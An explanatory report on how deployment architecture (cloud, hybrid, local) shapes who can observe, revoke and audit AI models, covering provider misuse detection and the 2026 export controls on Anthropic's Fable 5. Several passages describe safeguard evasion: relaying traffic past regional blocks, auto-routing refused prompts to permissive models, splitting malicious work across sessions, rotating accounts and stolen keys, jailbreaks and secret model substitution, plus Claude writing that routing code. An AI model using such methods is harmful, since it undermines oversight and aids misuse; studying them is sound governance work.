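# Regulating AI by deployment architecture: cloud-hosted, hybrid and local systems

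## Three kinds of deployment and what a rule can attach to

An AI model's deployment architecture covers where the trained model runs, who holds its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and what link to the supplier remains after delivery. A translation model can run in a data centre on another continent, on a traveller's own phone, or partly on each, and the traveller may see the same translation in every case. But the architecture affects who else can see the request, who can switch the model off, and who can later find out what it did. Lawmakers have mostly based AI rules on how powerful a model is or what people use it for. Fewer rules depend on the deployment architecture itself.

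### Weights and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A developer trains the network by feeding it huge amounts of text, images or other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. The first phase of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

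Inference happens after training, when somebody uses the model. For example, a person asks for a holiday plan, and the model applies what it learned about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary. Inference does not change the weights. The weights are a file that people can copy like any other, and anyone who has it can run the model with ordinary software and enough memory.

The memory a model needs depends partly on the number of weights and the bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), fills 16 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a technique called quantization, shrinks the file to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports versions with as few as 3 bits per weight, and gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model from January 2025. The original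 needs several servers, but quantized versions run on high-end consumer machines with broadly comparable quality. Another way to save memory is to load only part of the model. Apple keeps a model with 20 billion weights in a device's flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that a given request needs.

Small machines still have limits. *DTScribe* (2026) presents a tool that writes formal descriptions of digital twins (software counterparts of physical systems) and reports running it on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. In early experiments, some of the smaller models gave inconsistent results when they had to answer in a fixed format.

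### Cloud-hosted, local and hybrid

In a **cloud-hosted** deployment, users send text over a network to a server, which runs the model and sends back the answer. People do this through a website or an app, and programs do it through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for sending requests from one piece of software to another. The user never receives the model's weights.

In a **local** deployment, the model runs entirely on hardware the user controls and needs no external connection. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) applies the term both to end devices, such as laptops, and to a company's own infrastructure. A bank that runs a model in its own server room has a local deployment, even though its employees reach the model over the office network, because the bank is considered the user.

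A **hybrid** deployment puts some of the work or control on the user's side and the rest on a server. Splitting the work is the more familiar form. *Operationalizing Document AI* (2026) describes a system for reading scanned documents that sorts pages with a small model on its own machines, at about a tenth of a cent per page, and calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet over the internet only as a fallback. The system always calls Claude for the harder job of parsing a document's contents, at about three cents per document.

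Control of a model can be split between sites even when the model runs entirely inside the user's building, because it may depend on a login service, an encryption key or a management server elsewhere. If the login service is abroad and goes down, the local model may stop too. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for sharing inference among many institutions, therefore recommends listing these dependencies as well as the location of the chips.

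### Open and closed are a separate distinction

A model's weights are open if its developer has published them for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps them to itself or supplies them only under its own control. Bengio and colleagues divide access more finely, into seven levels that run from models outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and APIs, to full publication of weights, data and code. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model open source as programmers use the term. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch.

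Many open models run locally and many closed models run in the cloud, but plenty of deployments do not fit this pattern. People who download open weights can run them, as Bengio and colleagues put it, on "their own computers or cloud accounts". For example, any company with the servers can host DeepSeek-R1, in any country. Sokhansanj adds that an open model in a data centre is easier to oversee than the same model on a laptop, since a data centre generally requires a large investment and a physical site.

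Closed models can also run outside the cloud. Gemini Nano, a small closed model, runs on Android phones and works in airplane mode. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the data it processes stay on the device. Google also offers larger Gemini models for customers' own premises. Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, describes a fully disconnected version on hardware that Google supplies, and Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* confirms that this platform needs no connection to Google's cloud ("air-gapped" means physically cut off from outside networks). The customer hosts and manages the platform. A sister product also runs on the customer's premises, but Google manages the hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, that hardware is attached to the customer's local network.

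Six deployments cover most of the combinations.

| Deployment | Where the computation runs | Who has the weights | Link to the supplier after delivery | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an API | Servers of the developer or its cloud provider | The developer, and any host it trusts with them | Every request passes through it | Cloud-hosted |
| Closed model on a phone | The phone | The developer; the phone stores a copy | Not needed for use, but updates arrive through it | Local computation, hybrid control |
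| Closed model in a customer's isolated data centre | The customer's premises | The developer; the customer's site houses a copy | None needed for the model to run | Local |
| Open weights on a rented server | The host's data centre | Anyone who downloads them | None to the developer; a continuing one to the host | Cloud-hosted |
| Open weights on a laptop | The laptop | Anyone who downloads them | None | Local |
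| Local agent program that calls a cloud model | The program on the user's machine, the model on servers | The model's developer, if the model is closed | Every call to the model passes through it | Hybrid |

The phone falls between two kinds of deployment. Its model answers without a connection, so the computation is local. But Android updates the model in the background and keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days in case the update fails. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for app developers, says that a system service between the app and the model handles both the updates and the safety features. The user owns the phone but does not run this service.

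The agent program in the last row is software that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, and uses a language model to decide what to do next. *Parallax* (2026) presents OpenParallax, an agent program that keeps all processing on the user's machine except its calls to the model's API. When the model is in the cloud, the company that hosts it receives whatever text the program includes in those calls, so the paper's description of this design as complete data sovereignty is too strong.

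A single product can also move between kinds of deployment. In iOS 27, Apple's current phone software, app developers can use one programming interface for the on-device model and for cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, and can swap models while the app is running (Apple, *What's new in iOS 27*).

### Observable, revocable, auditable

These arrangements can be compared on three properties. A system is **observable** if someone other than the user can learn how people are using it while they use it. It is **revocable** if someone other than the user can stop, restrict or change it after supply. It is **auditable** if an examiner can establish afterwards which system ran and what it did, or can test the same system again.

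Each of these words is incomplete unless we say "by whom". It could be the user, the developer, the host (whoever operates the machines) or the state. These are often different parties. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model is not in general the company that serves it, and that neither is the person who sends the queries.

The first difference is who can observe how a model is used. The operator of an API service can monitor use and look for unusual activity. When open weights run on a laptop, the developer has no central point from which to observe use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect signals instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, but concedes that they do not close the gap. On a rented server, the developer cannot monitor use either, but the host knows who its customer is and how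 much computing the customer buys. A state will often see only what one of these companies records. To give states that information, some of the proposals that Ansari reviews would have cloud companies verify their customers' identities and keep records. In the isolated data centre, the developer sees nothing, but the customer's administrators can log every request an employee makes.

Revocation divides deployments differently, according to who holds a copy of the weights. A model's host can cut off a user, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) counts all of these powers as lost once a copy has been downloaded. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cited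 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which then had more than 3 million downloads a month, as a release that its developer could not reverse. If a customer runs a model on a rented server, the server provider can close the account, but the customer can then take the same weights to another provider.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use as two separate features of downloadable models. They should be kept separate because a developer may be able to do one but not the other. On the phone, Google can change the model or revoke access to it but, by its own account, cannot read what the user asks.

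The definition of "auditable" has two parts, a record of what happened and the ability to run the same thing again, and a deployment can satisfy one without the other. The operator of an API can log every exchange, but if it later replaces the model, an outside examiner can't retest the original. *DTScribe* identifies such provider-side updates as a risk to reproducibility, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the extra information providers publish about closed models does not generally solve this problem. With open weights, an examiner who has the same file, software and settings can test the laptop's model years later, but unless the user kept a log, nobody can tell what it did at a particular time. Good record-keeping helps where the operator controls the model. The document-reading system in *Operationalizing Document AI*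 registers each version of its local models, so its operator can tell which one was in use.

### What can trigger a legal duty

A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. For AI, three kinds of fact are available.

A **capability** trigger depends on how powerful the model is, or on a proxy for its power. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The threshold, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, counts only training, so the presumption is the same whether the model runs in the cloud or on a customer's own hardware.

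An **application** trigger depends on what the system is for. The same Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance lists a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter as high-risk, but not one that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy. One model could power both tools, but the classification depends on the purpose that the provider specifies, according to the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

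An **architecture** trigger depends on where the system runs, who holds its weights or what it connects to. For example, the US rules on connected vehicles cover a car only if it can communicate wirelessly with another network or device (eCFR, *ICTS Supply Chain*, 2025).

Whether the law should treat AI systems differently according to their deployment architecture, as well as their capability or use, depends on who can observe, revoke and audit what under each arrangement.

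## What the operator of a hosted model can see

In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study how well the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and how it evades the immune system. They planned to use gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can help vaccine developers but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The application named a military research institute as the site of the work, and Anthropic's staff decided to investigate further.

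Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that let dozens of life-science researchers use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through US servers to get around the regional block, and it used a type of service that keeps no record of what users write. Its developers had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Before the end of May, Anthropic had banned all the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other affected AI companies.

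The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, while its customers continued to reach Claude through partner companies that stored no data. Claude also helped edit the results of the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

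Anthropic picked this case as one of its most notable, and nobody outside the company can count the cases it missed. Its reports therefore cannot show how often detection succeeds, but they describe in detail how detection works and where it fails.

### From account to ban

Every user of a hosted model connects through an account or an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying customer to the server. The host can see an email address, a payment method and a network address, and any of these can be false. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location behind VPNs (services that reroute internet traffic). One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Stolen keys are harder to spot because they belong to real customers. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen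 keys, and switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a blocked country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

The filter in the chikungunya case was a classifier, a program trained to recognise particular kinds of content. It can block a request before the model answers. Classifiers can also push people towards weaker models. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals sent thousands of messages over several weeks to two of Anthropic's older models, because the classifiers on newer ones block such work. Anthropic judges that the models' help was mostly clerical.

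But a classifier has trouble judging intent. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. People can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less well when the developer spread the work over several small sessions.

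Logs help with this problem because they let the operator examine many conversations together. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off Claude as real people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Aleah Houze of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave reporters a similar example from hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in a later one. Logs also let an operator search past activity. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and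 found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

At some point people have to take over from the software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who review what a user was doing, try to identify who is behind it, and then ban the accounts. Some investigations start with outside tips. A research group that tracks Russia's Wagner organisation led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to another in Kenya. Investigators at an AI company may see a propaganda campaign while its creators are still writing it, earlier than a social media company can. Once the campaign goes live, they lose sight of it and have to rely on public sources.

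A ban cuts off a user's access to the model, but the user keeps whatever the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a state surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models at the customer's premises, so the ban ended the consultant's design work but left the platform running. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works offline. Bans can also come too late. Suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, and they needed only hours after first accessing one company's systems to start stealing its data in bulk.

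### Thirty days of logs

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and required that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days. The change affected organisations that had such agreements with Anthropic directly or used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It did not affect consumer plans, whose data Anthropic already kept.

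Anthropic's main concern was jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It suspects that no provider can currently prevent all of them, so it wants to keep records that help it detect successful ones quickly and shut them down. It gave this reasoning in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a response to an order restricting foreigners' access to the model, and conceded that retention "carries real costs for us with customers".

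Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes those burdens in more detail. Many businesses must follow strict rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. If a new supplier stores their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. After consulting more than 100 companies, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September 2026, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of activity and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at the activity. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention again. OpenAI previewed its own system a month earlier and says that the system can detect risks over time without access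 to sensitive customer data.

The new arrangement should work well for a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It offers much less protection if the customer misuses the model or resells access to people who do, since the warning then goes to someone with a reason to ignore it. The chikungunya platform was a customer of this kind. A lot therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic decides which customers are eligible.

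Anthropic was free to change its 30-day retention rule quickly because it had set the rule itself. In June it considered the rule necessary for safety, and by September it had waived it for some of its largest customers while it built a replacement.

### Misuse across accounts and hosts

Even with full logs, an operator may struggle to tell which accounts belong together. Anthropic's largest example involves distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic says the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran a covert campaign to collect Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Because banning accounts one at a time achieves little,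 Anthropic now tries to trace them to an organisation and act against all of them together.

Other misuse involves several companies' models, and no single operator sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different models at different stages of their work. After the bans in May, the developer of the chikungunya platform automated the switching between models. Before releasing a new version, the developer ran a test with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

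The more permissive model may be an open-weight model running on somebody else's server. A company that offers such a model as an online service can screen requests, keep logs and ban users, just as Anthropic does. If it does very little of this, nobody observes the use, even though the company could. Companies that only rent out servers see less, and some clouds are designed so that even their operators cannot inspect what customers run on them. Ansari draws on earlier work to argue that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave much open-model use ungoverned.

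### Which model answered?

Users and auditors, however, cannot see what is running on the host's servers. A host can update a model after an audit or secretly substitute another company's model, and Anthropic found some hosts that had made such substitutions.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using certain coding tools, and relayed to Claude some of the requests that showed these signs. A criminal group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, but connected customers to a different model and stole their login details.

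An auditor who tested Kimi over the internet during those ten days might have been testing Claude without knowing it. DeepSeek's selective relaying is a bigger problem for auditors, because an auditor and a customer could send the same question with different tools and reach different models. If the weights are public, the auditor can run a copy and compare the answers. With a closed model, the auditor has to trust the host or ask for technical evidence such as attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. Ansari says regulators should plan for hosts that subvert attestation or lie about which model they serve.

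### How ready the tools are

Ansari's paper looks more broadly at which of these tools a regulator could use. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement while models are in use, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". According to Ansari, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but that technology may not satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack.

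Ansari considers attacks by adversaries with three levels of capability in four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further) or builds a system around it. The tools work if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, which is unsurprising because a deployer generally controls the servers that run the monitoring. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may remain.

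The evidence comes from four vendors, and the ratings apply only to models that major commercial providers serve. Ansari treats consumer hardware and independently hosted open weights as gaps in coverage. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when one-step differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they counted as disagreement. A sample of seven is too small to measure agreement reliably, so the figure of fifteen is best treated as approximate.

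### Cloud companies as intermediaries

In an earlier proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud providers, the companies that own the computers, should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers in four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record-keepers, they would record how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their activities, such as whether a developer has reported a large training run. As enforcers, they would refuse or withdraw computing power when a customer breaks the rules. Banks already do similar work under money-laundering laws, as do airlines when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding.

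Much of this would not require reading customers' data. Cloud providers have billing records and basic technical information about how their hardware is used. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training from inference and to estimate the amount of computation. A provider could not tell from this information what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To learn that, it would need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

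The proposal focused on customers who rent enough computing power to build or run the most advanced systems. It left out services that provide a ready-made model, so it did not directly address, for example, how Anthropic deals with people who send prompts to Claude. Heim and colleagues noted that the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too.

The United States began to address record-keeping in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement, but Ansari now lists the order as revoked. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how identity checks would operate for inference. A company that rents thousands of chips for a training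 run is easy to identify, but a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

Parts of the proposal remain as company practice. Anthropic checks some users' identities, and partners helped it dismantle the chikungunya relay. These measures depend on what each company is willing to do, and they are most likely to affect customers of companies that already monitor use.

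### Seeing and acting

A company that hosts a model can notice misuse, but it still has to decide what to do about it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possibly breaking the company's rules. According to OpenAI's letter to a Canadian minister, human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold for doing so.

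Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, according to Canadian police, the owner of the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, in February 2026. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that the shooter had evaded OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts, and that the company discovered the second account only after the police released the shooter's name.

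OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter is easier to fault in hindsight. A lower threshold for reporting would also send police reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone, and more private conversations would reach the state. But OpenAI set the threshold, and its staff decided that this case fell below it. British Columbia has since sued the company for not notifying the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the shooter had used a local model, no company would have seen the conversations, so there would have been none to sue for failing to report them.

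## Export controls on model weights and on access to hosted models

A government can also block access to a hosted model through the company that hosts it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. The department acted under export law, which lawmakers designed for things that move, such as machine tools, chips and blueprints. A hosted model stays on its servers and only the prompts and answers travel, so lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to require a licence.

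### What counts as an export

Most US controls on civilian products with military uses come from the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology". The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among more than 40 countries, defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". For example, a chipmaking machine is a good, and the drawings needed to build it are technology. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, this category could conceivably include fully trained AI models.

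The simplest kind of export is sending or taking a controlled item out of the country, physically or over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export rules have long covered source code and electronic transmissions of unpublished technical data.

Some transfers count as exports even though nothing leaves the country. If a company in California gives controlled drawings to an Indian engineer who is in the United States on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a **deemed export**. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay from June 2026, quotes the regulation as covering any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

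In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that letting a person see an item briefly does not necessarily "release" its technology. Potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal anything. By this reasoning, a foreign visitor who walks past a controlled machine has not received an export unless the visit reveals how to build or use it. The definition of a deemed export also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers execute.

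The regulations do not cover published technology. The Harvard essay connects this exception with the First Amendment, which protects free access to information. The exception also makes practical sense, because an export licence requirement cannot keep a foreign government from reading something that anyone can download. Open weights can qualify as published, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that this depends on the terms of the model's licence.

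The US Commerce Department usually controls a product by adding it to a public list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. It can also send a private letter informing a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and often a first step towards public restrictions. A letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

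### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list as part of a broader rule on AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Running 10^26 operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second.

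The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export the controlled weights to Tier 3, which included China. In other countries outside the United States, only companies based in Tier 1 (the United States and close allies) could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting.

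The rule therefore depended on both the amount of computation used to train a model and where its weights were stored, not on who sent it prompts. A developer that kept its weights on servers in Virginia and answered prompts from users in Paris was not moving the weights.

Two exemptions narrowed the rule further. The first covered published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the second, which covered closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if their training had passed the threshold. The second exemption makes sense because a foreign buyer who could download the stronger model would have little reason to steal the weaker one. It also meant that each advance in open models would free some closed models from control.

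According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, officials exempted open weights because nobody can practically stop a file from spreading once it is published. A separate Just Security article on open models adds that controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy what makes the models open. But if two developers had trained equally capable models with the same amount of computation, and only one had published its weights, the rule would have controlled only the unpublished model, which fewer people could obtain. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the controls therefore reached only a narrow class of models.

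The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay treats the entry for weights as gone, while Reddie describes it as unenforced. Either way, Commerce had no working control on model weights when it wrote to Anthropic a year later.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

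Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side of what followed, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described export controls as a reluctant last resort.

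In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports (*Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

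Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the licence requirement covered all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the requirement the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

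Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The difficulty goes beyond the false names and rerouted traffic that Anthropic's investigators already deal with. A network address gives some evidence of where a user is, but it doesn't show whether an engineer in Boston is French or American. Many users also reach a model through an employer's account or another company's product, so Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of people with whom it had no direct relationship. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a sales tool or coding program could break the rules if it automatically passed a foreign employee's request to one of the two models.

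Anthropic objected to the government's evidence and procedure. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new models at all.

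These tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them. But Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Sacks's account includes no comparison with other models, so it is hard to tell how much additional danger Fable 5 posed.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process for doing so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A private letter to one company made it hard to judge whether the government was treating Anthropic fairly.

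The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had considered "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone other than the approved user. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

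Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the terms Lutnick announced, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised officials early access to the model and its safeguards for testing before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

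During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

So the order produced a fix, although it is unclear whether Anthropic would have made one anyway. It also gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's releases, and the published terms do not limit that role to foreign users. By October, Conner (2026) was writing in *The Many Open Questions* about a wider framework for AI models that the administration had not made public.

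### Is access an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights because they are the technology itself. The Harvard essay agrees that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

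The theory about answers relies on the definition of technology as information. If a foreigner asks a model how to build a controlled device and gets a usable reply, the reply may be controlled technology, and the user has certainly received it. According to a Just Security article on AI outputs, researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested a related idea under the separate rules for weapons. They worked with a specialist in those rules and tried publicly available models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as controlled technical data.

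That result supports controls on particular answers more than it supports Lutnick's letter, which named the two models but identified no dangerous answers. The Harvard essay adds that answers a model has not yet written are only potential information, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

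The remaining theory, that using the model is itself an export, would justify the whole order but is the hardest to reconcile with Commerce's past practice. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says cloud companies have based their compliance work on this understanding for nearly twenty years. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, design or source code.

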